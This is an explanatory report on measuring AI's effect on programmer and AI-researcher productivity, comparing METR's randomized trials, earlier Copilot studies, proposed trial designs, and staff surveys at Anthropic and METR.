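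A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that hourly pay rewards slow work. The authors had considered paying a bonus for each finished task, but worried that developers would split their tasks or lower their standards. Hourly pay would distort the comparison only if it slowed developers more when they used AI than when they didn't. That is possible, since waiting for a model gives developers an excuse to dawdle, but nothing in the study suggests that it explains the result.

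### A participant's account

In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, Ruben Bloom, a participant who works on LessWrong's code, describes work that the trial may have missed. He held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI, because the coin flip might have required him to do them that way. He also left out large, open-ended projects because small, well-defined tasks seemed to suit the study better, although he thought AI might have helped more with the large ones.

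Random assignment can't correct for this, because it makes a fair comparison only among the tasks that developers submit. If other participants chose tasks as Bloom did, the trial understated AI's value for their work as a whole. The authors knew that the tasks were smaller than usual, but were unsure which way this would skew the result, because experts also work especially fast on small, clear tasks.

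Bloom also wrote that he had often lost time by looking at social media while a prompt ran and staying there long after it finished, though he did this less during the trial, when he was more conscientious. He found it plausible that AI had been slowing him down at the time, but much harder to believe that the models available a few months later would. A trial of this size gives some information about the group but almost none about any one developer. METR's estimate for Bloom alone ranged from a 200% slowdown to a 40% speedup.

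### Why earlier trials found speedups

Earlier randomized trials of coding tools had all found the opposite. The best known tested GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible, and gave some of them Copilot. According to *Dear Diary* (2024), a paper on a later workplace trial, 95 professional programmers took part in the web server trial in spring 2022, and those with Copilot needed 55.8% less time, a speed factor of about 2.3x.

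Zheyuan Cui and colleagues studied ordinary work in three field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and another company. Developers with an AI assistant completed 26% more pull requests. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers the same task, designed to resemble real work at a large company. Those with AI were about 21% faster.

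| Trial | Participants | Work | Outcome | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 professional programmers | One small program, written from scratch | Time | 55.8% less |
| Cui and colleagues | Developers at three companies | Their ordinary jobs | Number of pull requests | 26% more |
| Paradis and colleagues | 96 Google engineers | One assigned task | Time | About 21% faster |
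| Becker and colleagues | 16 open-source developers | 246 tasks of their own | Time | 19% more |

Better models can't explain the difference, because the Copilot and field experiments used models weaker than GPT-4, while METR's developers used some of the best models of early 2025. How developers used the tools may have contributed, since they can ignore an autocomplete suggestion in a second but may spend several minutes prompting an agent and checking its work.

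The type of task probably matters more. A simple web server suits AI because it is short, requires no knowledge of a million lines of existing code, can be checked with automatic tests, and probably resembles many programs the model saw in training. METR's developers had to make changes that fit with years of earlier decisions and would satisfy a demanding reviewer.

Experience may also explain part of the difference between the trials. Someone starting from nothing can gain a lot from a model that supplies the usual solution, but a developer with five years on a project often knows a better one. In METR's trial, the slowdown was smaller on less familiar tasks, and Becker and colleagues note that Cui's team also found signs that familiarity reduces the benefit. The trials therefore conflict less than their headline figures suggest.

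The field experiments also differ in what they measured. A developer who used to submit ten pull requests a month could split the same work into thirteen smaller ones, raising the count by 30%. Cui's 26% increase in pull requests may be a real gain in output, but the count alone isn't enough to distinguish that from a change in how developers divide their work.

Who ran each study also matters. Several of the Copilot experiment's authors worked at GitHub or its owner, Microsoft, which sell the tool, and the Google trial tested the company's own engineers. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes METR's trial as the first independent randomized trial among the studies it covers. The company trials used sound randomization and are still useful evidence, but companies have less reason to choose a setting where their product is likely to do badly.

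### What it says about AI research

METR ran the trial partly because it wanted to know when AI might greatly speed up AI research, and it preferred projects relevant to such research. At least 40 of the 246 tasks came from four machine learning libraries: Flair, scikit-learn, GPT-NeoX and Hugging Face's Transformers. Only 12 of these came from GPT-NeoX and Transformers, which people use to train and run large language models. AI sped Anthony up on his ten GPT-NeoX tasks, but ten tasks are far too few to show that AI helps more with this kind of work.

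Engineers who maintain the main training code at an AI company probably resemble METR's developers most closely, since they are experts working on large systems they know well. AI is better suited to the work of researchers who write new code for each experiment and may discard it a week later. The trial also excluded much of what both groups do, including reviewing other people's code, discussing designs, choosing which experiments to run, and waiting for the results.

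The tools are also long out of date. By February 2026, METR thought it likely that AI was helping developers more than it had a year earlier, although its second trial could not reliably measure how much. 0.84x is therefore a poor estimate of today's speedup to use in a takeoff model. The figure is still useful as a historical reference point, because anyone who claims that AI was already making expert programmers much faster in early 2025 needs to explain why a fair comparison found no sign of it in these projects.

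The perception gap is more likely to apply to AI researchers today. The reasons Anthony gave for it, enjoyment and sunk costs, don't depend on a particular model, and AI company staff rely on the same kind of judgment when they answer questions about their own productivity. But the gap may not be the same size. METR's developers estimated a speed factor of 1.25x, while the measured factor was 0.84x, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing every survey answer by 1.5 would be a mistake. When an agent finishes a day's work in ten minutes, people can easily see that it has saved time, but they may still be badly wrong about how much.

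The obvious way to measure the effect of newer tools would be to repeat the trial, but developers would have to be willing to do about half of their tasks without AI. After the early-2025 study, one participant told METR that he was unlikely to agree to that again.

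## Running a trial when developers will not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. It published the results six months later but called them unreliable. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more developers now refused to work without AI, which probably led the trial to underestimate AI's benefit.

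### The design and the raw results

As in the first trial, METR randomly allowed or banned AI on each task that developers submitted. Ten of the original 16 developers returned, and METR recruited 47 more from a more varied set of projects, including smaller and less mature ones. Together they supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. METR paid them $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial.

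| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more | 0.84x |
| 10 returning, late 2025 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more | 1.22x |
| 47 new, late 2025 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more | 1.04x |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither group shows a clear speedup. The evidence of a change between the trials is stronger. If the two estimates for the original developers were independent, a difference this large would appear by chance only about one time in forty. But the ten who returned may not be typical of the original 16, since they agreed to give up AI on about half their tasks for a third of the pay.

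METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the data suggest that recent models speed developers up materially. In its fuller account, METR (2026) more cautiously calls the trial very weak evidence for how much AI's effect had grown since early 2025.

### Missing developers and missing tasks

METR's main explanation is selection effects, which are distortions caused by differences between the people or tasks in a study and those left out. A growing share of developers said they did not want to do half their work without AI, even when METR paid them to work on tasks they chose. If AI helps these developers more than it helps the others, the trial underestimates the average speedup.

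METR knows what developers who refused to work without AI expected from it, but not how much it helped them. Developers in the first trial were too optimistic overall but had some idea of where AI would help most. Expectations are therefore probably some guide to who gains, and the later trial's estimate of the speedup is probably biased downward. METR attributes most of the refusals to rising expectations of AI. The pay cut probably contributed too, but the trial can't separate the effects of pay and tools because both changed together.

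Of the developers who did join, 30% to 50% told METR in a survey that they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, because being assigned to do them without AI would be too painful. This also biases the estimated speedup downward, and more predictably, because developers choose which tasks to withhold based on how much they expect AI to help.

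The effect can be strong. Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks to do. Six are small fixes that take two hours with or without AI. Three are new features that take four hours by hand and two with AI. The last is a rewrite that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI.

| Tasks submitted | Hours by hand | Hours with AI | Speed uplift from total hours | Speed uplift from averaged logarithms |
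|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 44 | 20 | 2.2x | 1.55x |
| All except the rewrite | 24 | 18 | 1.33x | 1.26x |
| Only the six small fixes | 12 | 12 | 1x | 1x |

The last column is closer to METR's method, which uses logarithms and so gives a 20-hour task no more weight than a two-hour one. If the developer withholds one task, the result falls from 1.55x to 1.26x. If the developer also withholds the features, even a perfectly randomized trial would show no effect. Recruiting more developers who behave the same way would not help, because a larger sample narrows the confidence interval but doesn't remove the bias.

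The 2.2x figure may also be wrong. If nobody would have spent 20 hours doing the rewrite by hand, the rewrite resembles METR's "Cadillac tasks", and the value the trial missed is worth much less than the 18 hours saved.

### Problems after the coin flip

Some developers submitted tasks and then did not finish them when METR assigned them to the group without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks in that group. Withholding a task before the coin flip at least leaves a fair comparison among the remaining tasks, but abandoning it afterwards does not. If developers give up on the tasks that prove slowest by hand, only the quicker ones remain in the group without AI, and AI looks less useful than it is. METR's adjustment for forecast times would correct part of this bias, but not the part caused by tasks that turned out harder than the developer had forecast.

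Some developers also told METR that AI affected the quality of their code, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote. Comparing hours alone therefore understates the gain for developers who spend the time they save on extra tests, and overstates it for those who accept sloppier code. An evaluator could check for this bias by asking reviewers to grade the code without telling them whether the developer had used AI.

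Even the hours were hard to record, because developers often worked on something unrelated while an agent was running. Suppose a developer runs two agents at once and finishes two tasks in three hours, when each would have taken three hours by hand. She has doubled her output. If she logs three hours for each task, the trial records no speedup. If she logs only the minutes she spent writing prompts and reading code, the trial records a huge speedup, because it leaves out the time she lost switching her attention between tasks. Logged hours can therefore overstate or understate the speedup, though counting the same hours twice always understates it.

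METR judged these later problems less severe than the missing developers and tasks. It considers its estimate a likely lower bound on AI's effect on these developers. Selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but the missing developers probably include the most active users of AI. The real gain could still be smaller than the estimate, because lower-quality work or a shift toward tasks that suit AI could make the time savings overstate it.

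### How much did the effect vary?

METR published the data, so others could look for signs of the missing speedups. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), the blogger TFD estimated that AI reduced task times by 6% across the whole sample. The estimated reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest.

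A second model let the effect of AI differ between developers. The average saving in this model was 7%, and the largest for any one developer was 25%, a speed factor of 1.33x.

TFD also gives a rough guess at what the trial would have found without selection. It assumes that half of the tasks and half of the developers are missing, and that the missing ones resemble those with the highest measured savings. For tasks, adding the seven-point difference between the two kinds to half the sample raises the average saving to roughly 10%. The same adjustment for missing developers, based on the developer with the largest saving, gives about 28%. TFD averages the two results to get a saving of about 20%, or a 1.25x speedup.

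TFD warns that this can't truly correct for selection, because nobody has data on the missing work. After an earlier version of the analysis gave odd results, TFD chose the one-hour threshold through some experimentation, deliberately favoring a large difference between tasks. TFD did not estimate the uncertainty and does not present 20% as a best guess.

The 20% figure is not an upper limit either, even though several of the assumptions lean toward high speedups, because the calculation can only extrapolate from tasks that developers submitted. If they withheld every task that AI would make ten times faster, the data would not show it. In the earlier example, someone who analyzed only the six small fixes would find no variation and might wrongly conclude that leaving out the other tasks made little difference.

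### Alternative designs

Studies outside programming face the same problem. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run similar studies in fields such as biosecurity and education. AI is now so common in everyday work that it is hard to define a control group and keep AI out of it, and models can change during a study. Solutions from the interviews include shared libraries of tasks, fixed versions of models, natural experiments and phased rollouts.

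If the experimenter gives everyone the same task and randomly assigns who may use AI, developers can't withhold work. The results are also easier to grade, since everyone is trying to produce the same thing. But the trial is less realistic. METR's developers worked on code they knew well and on problems they had chosen, and neither is usually true of an assigned task. Participants must also still agree to work without AI.

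An evaluator could avoid that last problem by reusing old measurements of people working without AI. *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on LessWrong, proposes giving the same tasks to engineers with the latest tools and comparing their times with the old ones. It roughly estimates that testing each new model on 50 tasks, at about an hour per task, would cost around $10,000, and perhaps ten times as much with experts in a field such as AI research. Suitable tasks are running out, because the old ones are becoming less relevant to current work and AI can often do them alone, in which case an evaluator learns little about people working with AI.

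The same post suggests comparing people who use the current model with people who use the next one. Nobody has to give up AI, so new tasks are easy to find. But AI companies try to improve their models on the kind of valuable, easily checked task that an evaluator would choose, so the measured gain may be larger than engineers experience in their jobs. The comparison also doesn't measure the gain over working without AI. An evaluator could calculate that by multiplying the gains from successive models, but would still need a reliable figure for the first model's gain over no AI.

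Another option is to randomize developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. This removes most of the incentive to withhold particular tasks, but METR expects even more people to refuse, and the results are less precise. If developers typically differ in speed by a factor of about 1.6, even on similar work, a trial would need roughly 160 of them for an 80% chance of detecting a true speedup of 1.25x. Paying each of them for a 40-hour week would cost $320,000 at $50 an hour, or $960,000 at $150.

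METR is also considering shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay. People may tolerate a week without AI when they would refuse several months. At the original rate, a 40-hour week for 16 developers would cost $96,000. But developers can wait until the week is over to do the work that AI would speed up most. The experimenter could reduce this problem by collecting the list of tasks before announcing the dates, but developers will always be able to put off some work.

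A company could go further and withdraw AI from randomly chosen teams for a period. This would come closest to the measurement needed for takeoff models, because the company could observe whole projects, including meetings and waiting time. But if AI doubles a team's output, the company loses half a week of the team's usual output for each week without it, and this loss grows as AI becomes more useful. Developers who have grown used to AI may also be slower without it than they once were, which would exaggerate the benefit. A phased rollout, in which some teams receive a new model before others, loses less output but measures only the improvement over the old model.

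Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and a US export-control order shut it down three days later. Access returned on July 1. Yining Hua of Harvard treated the shutdown as a natural experiment in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026). Most of the affected developers went back to Claude Opus 4.8, and their merge rates barely changed, even though Opus 4.8 had scored 69.2% on a difficult coding benchmark where Fable 5 scored 80.0%.

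This is evidence about the value of a better model rather than the value of AI overall, because developers still had a capable agent throughout the shutdown. Switching models may also have changed the agent's speed and usage limits. The number of merged changes also depends on how quickly other people review them, so a better model could save developers time without raising that number within a few weeks.

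### Trials with the agents of 2026

Randomized trials published since METR's February update have mostly used fixed tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest comparison of AI with no AI. Five of its authors tried to reproduce results from 20 published papers, half in machine learning and half in the social sciences. Each attempted ten papers, using an AI agent (OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4) for five chosen at random.

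Work without AI took 2.11 times as long as work with it. The true factor was probably higher, because five of the 25 attempts without AI reached the three-hour limit and none with AI did. The 2.11x may also greatly understate the saving in human effort, because it compares the length of whole sessions. The agent completed 19 of its 25 attempts without help after the initial setup, and a person could have done other work while it ran.

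Nadgir and colleagues could rely on themselves to finish the attempts without AI, which METR could not expect of its paid volunteers. But five authors are a small and unusual sample, and they had no independently verified answers to check each reproduction against. The task also suits agents. Participants most often found the agent useful for installing software and running existing code. AI researchers do plenty of this, but they also have to decide which new experiment is worth running, which the trial did not test.

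METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that is closer to AI research. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing model further training) as much as possible. METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x.

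Nobody in the pilot had to work without AI, and because it assigned a single task, participants could not hold back tasks that suited AI. Counting only active hours also excluded time spent waiting. But the pilot covered one optimization task with a clear numerical score, the kind of work where a better model's advantage is most likely to show. This may partly explain why the pilot found a large gain from Fable 5 while Hua found almost none in ordinary merged work. Hua also compared Fable 5 with a newer version of Opus.

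*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) describes a much larger trial, which randomly selected some of 34,340 scientific manuscripts and gave their authors AI feedback. The trial measured revisions to the manuscripts and later use of AI tools, so it does not estimate how much faster the scientists worked. One practical advantage of the design is that the control group kept whatever tools it already used.

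No trial published by early December 2026 appears to have randomly assigned staff at a leading AI company to do their own research with and without AI. Published estimates for these researchers rely on how productive they judge themselves to be and on records of their work.

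## Surveying researchers inside and outside AI laboratories

The simplest way to find out how much AI speeds up AI researchers is to ask them. Surveys cost little, participants don't have to give up their AI tools, and they can answer for their whole job, including the meetings and planning that trials leave out. Self-reported speedups rose from about 1.15x in late 2024 to about 12x in autumn 2026. AI tools improved greatly over that period, but the survey questions and respondents also changed.

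### An early question about progress

Between November 2024 and March 2025, the *AI 2027* team asked a few researchers how many times faster AI assistance was making algorithmic progress across their whole company. The team summarized the answers of four frontier researchers as roughly 1.1x to 1.2x. It later listed five answers: 1.05–1.1x, 1.15x, 1.2x, 1.3x and 2x. The lowest came from someone who no longer did frontier research.

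The team did not adopt these numbers, and the scenario's website gave only 1.05x for December 2024. One reason was that researchers tend to forget how much smaller a gain in progress is than the gain in labor that produces it. Their other answers suggested that at least two respondents had confused these gains. The baselines also differed, since the survey asked about a world without any AI released after 2022, while the website's baseline also allowed AI from 2023.

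The survey had so few respondents that the correction matters more than the data. The team had no fixed formula for this correction, which lowered the typical gain from 20% to 5%. A team member later guessed that they had reached 1.05x mostly by their own judgment and used the survey as a check.

Later surveys mostly asked researchers about their own output, which they can judge more easily than their company's algorithmic progress. However, their answers are a less direct measure of the multiplier.

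### Anthropic's questionnaire

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the *Claude at Work Survey*, which 132 of the company's engineers and researchers answered in August 2025. They reported using Claude in 59% of their work, with an average gain in output of 50%. They recalled using it in 28% of their work a year earlier, with a gain of 20%.

About 14% of respondents chose the highest answer, a gain of more than 100%, so the average depends on the number Anthropic assigned to this group. If Anthropic counted each of them as a gain of 100% and their true gain was 300%, the average should have been 78% instead of 50%.

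Anthropic also asked about each kind of task separately. For most kinds, people said they spent slightly less time and produced considerably more. But the questionnaire's examples of "output volume" were lines of code, documents and plots, and the amount of these that someone produces may have little to do with their value. Some people spent much more time on tasks when they used Claude, because they had to clean up its code or kept working on problems they would once have abandoned.

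Staff estimated that nobody would have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work otherwise, including dashboards, documentation, extra tests, and experiments that were not worth running by hand. Since they used Claude in 59% of their work, these new tasks made up about 16% of everything they did. A 1.5x gain in output would then be a gain in value of between about 1.26x, if the new tasks were worth nothing, and 1.5x, if they were worth as much as everything else. The calculation is rough because it treats shares of work as shares of output, but it suggests that low-value tasks alone could not have accounted for most of the reported gain.

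Self-selection and the lack of anonymity are bigger problems. Anthropic got 68 responses by posting the survey in internal chat channels and another 64 by messaging 207 people directly. People with strong feelings about Claude were probably more likely to reply. The first question asked for the respondent's name, and Anthropic acknowledges that employees may have exaggerated the benefits of their employer's product. It recommends anonymous surveys in future.

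The company also addressed METR's finding that developers overestimated how much AI had helped them. It argued that AI had slowed those developers down on the kinds of work that its own staff do not give to Claude, such as work requiring a lot of unwritten knowledge. This may explain some of the difference in speed, but it is less convincing as a defense of self-reports, because METR's developers could also choose not to use AI when it did not suit a task, and they still misjudged its effect.

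### Polls about new models

Anthropic also began to include staff polls in its system cards, which describe the abilities and risks of new models. For Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, it asked fewer than 20 people, chosen for their heavy use of AI. Their median estimated speedup was 2x and their mean was above 3x. For Claude Opus 4.6, in early 2026, it asked 16 people, who reported gains from 30% to 700%. The median gain was 100% (a 2x speedup) and the mean was 152% (2.52x).

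In a sample of 16, one person's answer can change the mean a lot. If the person who reported an eightfold speedup had reported the median instead, the mean would have fallen from 2.52x to about 2.15x.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a much lower estimate in a podcast interview that February, saying that coding models provided a total speedup of 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. He was apparently describing the effect on the company's overall work, so he and his staff could both have been right.

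A larger poll followed in March 2026, when Anthropic asked 130 people how much Mythos Preview improved their productivity compared with having no AI. In the model's system card, Anthropic reported that answers varied widely and had a geometric mean of about 4x. A geometric mean averages ratios by multiplying them, so 2x and 8x average to 4x instead of 5x. The Decoder, a technology news site, described the 4x as a median and reported that Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because of METR's research.

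Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic said AI had made research across the company significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was going twice as fast.

The highest figure comes from *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra of METR reported in November that Anthropic staff estimated their uplift from the company's internal models at about 12x. She described these estimates as informal self-reports, so they deserve less weight than a poll with a known question and sample.

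| Date | Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 to March 2025 | Five current or former frontier researchers | Algorithmic progress at their company | Median 1.2x |
| August 2025 | 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers | How much they got done in the same time | Mean 1.5x |
| Late 2025 | Fewer than 20 heavy users at Anthropic | Their productivity with Opus 4.5 | Median 2x, mean above 3x |
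| Early 2026 | 16 Anthropic staff | Their productivity with Opus 4.6 | Median 2x, mean 2.52x |
| March 2026 | 130 Anthropic staff | Their productivity with Mythos Preview | Geometric mean about 4x |
| Autumn 2026 | Anthropic staff, informally | Their uplift from internal models | About 12x |

The rows are not comparable, so a curve should not be fitted to the last column. Only the first row concerns algorithmic progress, and the Opus 4.5 poll over-represented heavy users. The 2.52x figure is an ordinary mean of answers from 16 people, while the 4x figure is a geometric mean from 130. A geometric mean is never higher than the ordinary mean of the same answers, so comparing the two figures probably understates the increase, unless the larger group contained more enthusiastic people.

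The meaning of 12x also depends on the question. If it refers to value, a researcher at Anthropic now does a year's worth of work every month, which is roughly how Cotra interprets it. She had separately estimated from the company's measured progress that AI must be making research labor about ten times more effective, as if everyone had ten days for each calendar day. She calls this estimate very uncertain but notes that the staff's answer is surprisingly close. The agreement is some evidence for a large gain. However, staff may instead have been estimating how much AI speeds up their current tasks, which would be a much weaker claim.

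### The dispute over the 4x figure

The same ambiguity led Greenblatt to criticize the Mythos poll. In the Redwood Research post that gave the 1.55x guess, he complained that Anthropic had said almost nothing about how it obtained the 4x figure. He wanted to know the exact question and how long people had spent answering it. He also could not tell whether Anthropic believed the number, since the company wrote in the system card only that it took the number seriously and that the number matched its experience.

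Greenblatt's own guess is about serial labor acceleration. He guessed a higher figure, about 1.75x, for research engineering alone. He thought that Anthropic employees who had considered the question in some detail would put the company-wide figure closer to 1.5x than to 4x. His guess is clearly defined, but it is still an opinion, based partly on conversations with such employees, and he describes it as low in both confidence and precision.

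A reader of the LessWrong post suggested two reasons why the poll might be misleading even if everyone answered honestly. First, people who have just received a new model tend to think of the tasks that used to fill their days and are now quick, and have not yet noticed which tasks now hold them up. Second, a company's speedup is not the average of its employees' speedups, because faster people may end up waiting for slower ones. Greenblatt agreed with the second point but doubted that it was the main reason for the gap.

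Some Anthropic employees seem to have overrated Mythos Preview in their early weeks of using it, when they claimed that it had independently made major research contributions. Anthropic investigated each claim and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic investigated only positive claims, so it could not have found cases where staff underrated the model. Even so, its findings are more direct evidence about perceptions at an AI company than METR's trial, which involved other people and much weaker models.

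In the system card, Anthropic also warned against treating the 4x figure as a speedup of research, and estimated that it corresponded to less than a doubling of overall progress. After Greenblatt's post, the company published more about the poll and its interpretation in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7.

### How a questionnaire can steer its answers

Anthropic also asked the staff who rated Opus 4.6 whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The company relied mainly on their answers when it argued in its February 2026 risk report that the model was not close to automating AI research.

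METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticizes the question about replacing researchers, not the uplift estimates, but most of the criticism would apply to any staff survey.

One problem was that the most skeptical option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who saw a 1% chance and one who saw a 49% chance would have given the same answer. This matters a great deal when the purpose is to show that a risk is very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

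The survey's wording also revealed what Anthropic expected. In the opening line, Anthropic told employees that their answers were a main input for ruling in or out "ASL-4", one of the company's safety levels. The heading of the most important table referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this might lead people to understate what the model could do.

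Anthropic then contacted the five people whose answers implied a higher chance, but not the others. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, though it received only summaries of the conversations. But following up only on answers that implied a higher chance is likely to reduce their number, even without pressure. One of the five never gave a direct answer, and METR criticized Anthropic for counting this person as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

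METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind. METR based this judgment on its own evaluations and the lack of credible reports, months after release, that the model had automated a field of research.

Anthropic asked 18 people the same sort of question about Mythos Preview but did not follow up. One person thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would have fallen after a discussion, as they had for Opus 4.6. The blogger thezvi noted in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that in a longer version of the survey, staff gave extremely different answers about what Mythos could already do and what it would probably do within three months, so quoting the result without "within three months" would badly misreport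 it.

An employee might understate a model's abilities when the company hopes to rule out a danger and overstate them when asked how useful the company's product is, so no single correction would work for both kinds of answer.

### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

METR ran its own survey between February and April 2026 and tried to fix some of these problems. The 349 respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. They had been programming for 12 years on average, but had used AI agents for coding for only seven months.

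METR asked one question about speed and three about value, all concerning AI's effect around March 2026:

- The speed question was about how much longer people's tasks would take without AI.
- The first value question asked how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's.
- The second asked how many copies of them, with the same skills but no AI, their team would need to hire to replace them.
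- The third asked for a fraction of the value of their work. METR meant it to be the inverse of the first, so someone who would have needed two months should have answered one half.

The median answer to the speed question was 3x, and the medians for the three value questions were between 1.4x and 2x. METR had expected value to be lower than speed, and was surprised that the gap was not larger. Spending a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand is enough to raise the speed answer to 3.9x, even if the website has almost no value.

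Among the value questions, answers to the months question and the fraction question differed meaningfully, although METR had expected them to be about the same. Answers about copies were not clearly higher than the others, although METR had expected them to be the highest because coordinating several people takes effort. Respondents also differed on which version of the question they found most natural, but the results were similar when METR used each person's preferred version. A factor of 1.4 between questions meant to measure nearly the same thing is large when the result itself may be only 1.4x.

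The 4x that Anthropic's staff reported in a poll from the same month is closer to METR's median for speed than to its medians for value. METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys think of how long their current tasks would take without AI, which would exaggerate the gain. But Anthropic's staff had access to a stronger model than METR's respondents did, so part of the difference could be real.

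METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median answer was 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026, and a predicted 2.5x for March 2027. The 2025 figure is almost the same as the 1.32x speedup that developers in METR's first trial expected, and AI actually slowed those developers down. The survey respondents were different people doing different work, and many may well have gained from AI in 2025. Still, another year of experience does not seem to have made people's view of that period less optimistic.

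### Are the answers believable?

METR gave respondents penalty points for careless or contradictory answers. They got three points for saying they had used AI agents for longer than AI tools in general, and one if the parts of their working week added up to 150% or more. They also got points for contradictions between their value and speed answers, and for reporting that AI had become less useful over time. METR removed the 10 people with more than five points, or 3% of the original 359. About a third of respondents had no points, and the most common problem was an impossible total for the working week.

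METR's choice of limit doesn't affect most of the main results, though it can affect the median for speed. People's answers to the different value questions were moderately correlated. All this suggests that most respondents took the survey seriously and had a fairly stable impression of how much AI helped them. But the impression could still be wrong, since someone who believes that AI has doubled the value of her work will give consistent answers whether or not it has.

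METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. They knew about the earlier trial, which gave them more reason than the other groups to doubt their impressions. That knowledge may have made their answers more accurate, or it may have made them too skeptical. They may also do work that suits AI less well, or have less freedom to switch to work that suits it better. METR weakly favors the first explanation, but the survey can't show which is right because nobody measured how productive the staff really were.

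Respondents who used AI more, had more experience with it or worked at startups reported larger gains. This could be because practice makes AI more useful, or because enthusiasts both use AI more and think more highly of it.

METR examined the seven people who had answered 10x or more to at least two of the value questions. It looked at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain in value. Two others described AI abilities that METR found hard to believe. One did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR suspected that this had increased the quantity of work more than its value. The last two had not provided enough information to judge.

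This check is small and subjective, and some valuable work may not be public. But it is one of the few comparisons of large self-reported gains with what people produced, and METR did not find a convincing tenfold gain in value. The tools have improved since then, so the check doesn't refute the 12x reported at Anthropic in the autumn, but it is a reason to ask to see the work behind that figure.

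Another way to test people's answers is to ask what they would give up. If AI doubles the value of someone's work, they should be willing to give up a lot of pay to keep using it. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their estimated salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this broadly consistent with the reported gains, but weak evidence for them. It did not know people's salaries, so it had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate them from each person's employer and location. The answers also varied enormously, and some people offered more than their estimated pay.

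The main problem, which even perfect salary data would not solve, is that an employee's extra output mostly benefits the employer. A programmer whose output doubles but whose pay stays the same might offer no money to keep using AI. Another might offer a lot because AI makes the job more pleasant, whether or not it increases their output.

METR's survey sample is not representative. Many respondents came from the professional networks of METR's staff, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. Roughly 70% of respondents received payment, averaging $200, which may have attracted some people with no strong views about AI. More than a third were academics or PhD students, whose work may differ considerably from research at a leading AI company.

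METR found that published surveys generally report larger gains than experiments do, but it is unclear how much of the difference is exaggeration. Most of the experiments took place in 2024 or earlier, and most of the surveys in 2025 or later, when the tools were better. METR knows of only one study, its own early-2025 trial, that compared beliefs with measurements for the same people and the same quantity.

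### Writing a better survey

Surveys would improve most by stating exactly what respondents should estimate. METR recommends asking about value, and its months question is a good starting point. An evaluator could make it more precise by telling respondents that they may choose different tasks when they imagine working without AI, and whether "without AI" also rules out the tools of 2024. A figure for the whole company needs a separate question.

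The *AI 2027* team's experience suggests also asking people to explain their answers. A team member said he would have corrected the survey results less if respondents had shown how they got from faster labor to faster progress. A short interview would reveal misunderstandings about that step, as long as the interviewer questions everyone and not only those with surprising answers.

Recommendations differ on whom to survey. METR recommends managers, or people who study productivity within the company, because they are closer to decisions about whether spending on AI is worthwhile. They can also compare several people's work. But a manager who has approved a large AI budget has a reason to believe the spending is worthwhile. Greenblatt would rather hear from employees who understand the different definitions of uplift and are interested in forecasting, even if they are not typical of the staff.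 Redwood Research also suggests having an outside organization run the surveys, which would help make them comparable between companies. That organization could also keep respondents' names from the employer. Each group of respondents is likely to have its own bias, so the safest approach is to ask several groups the same question and report their answers separately.

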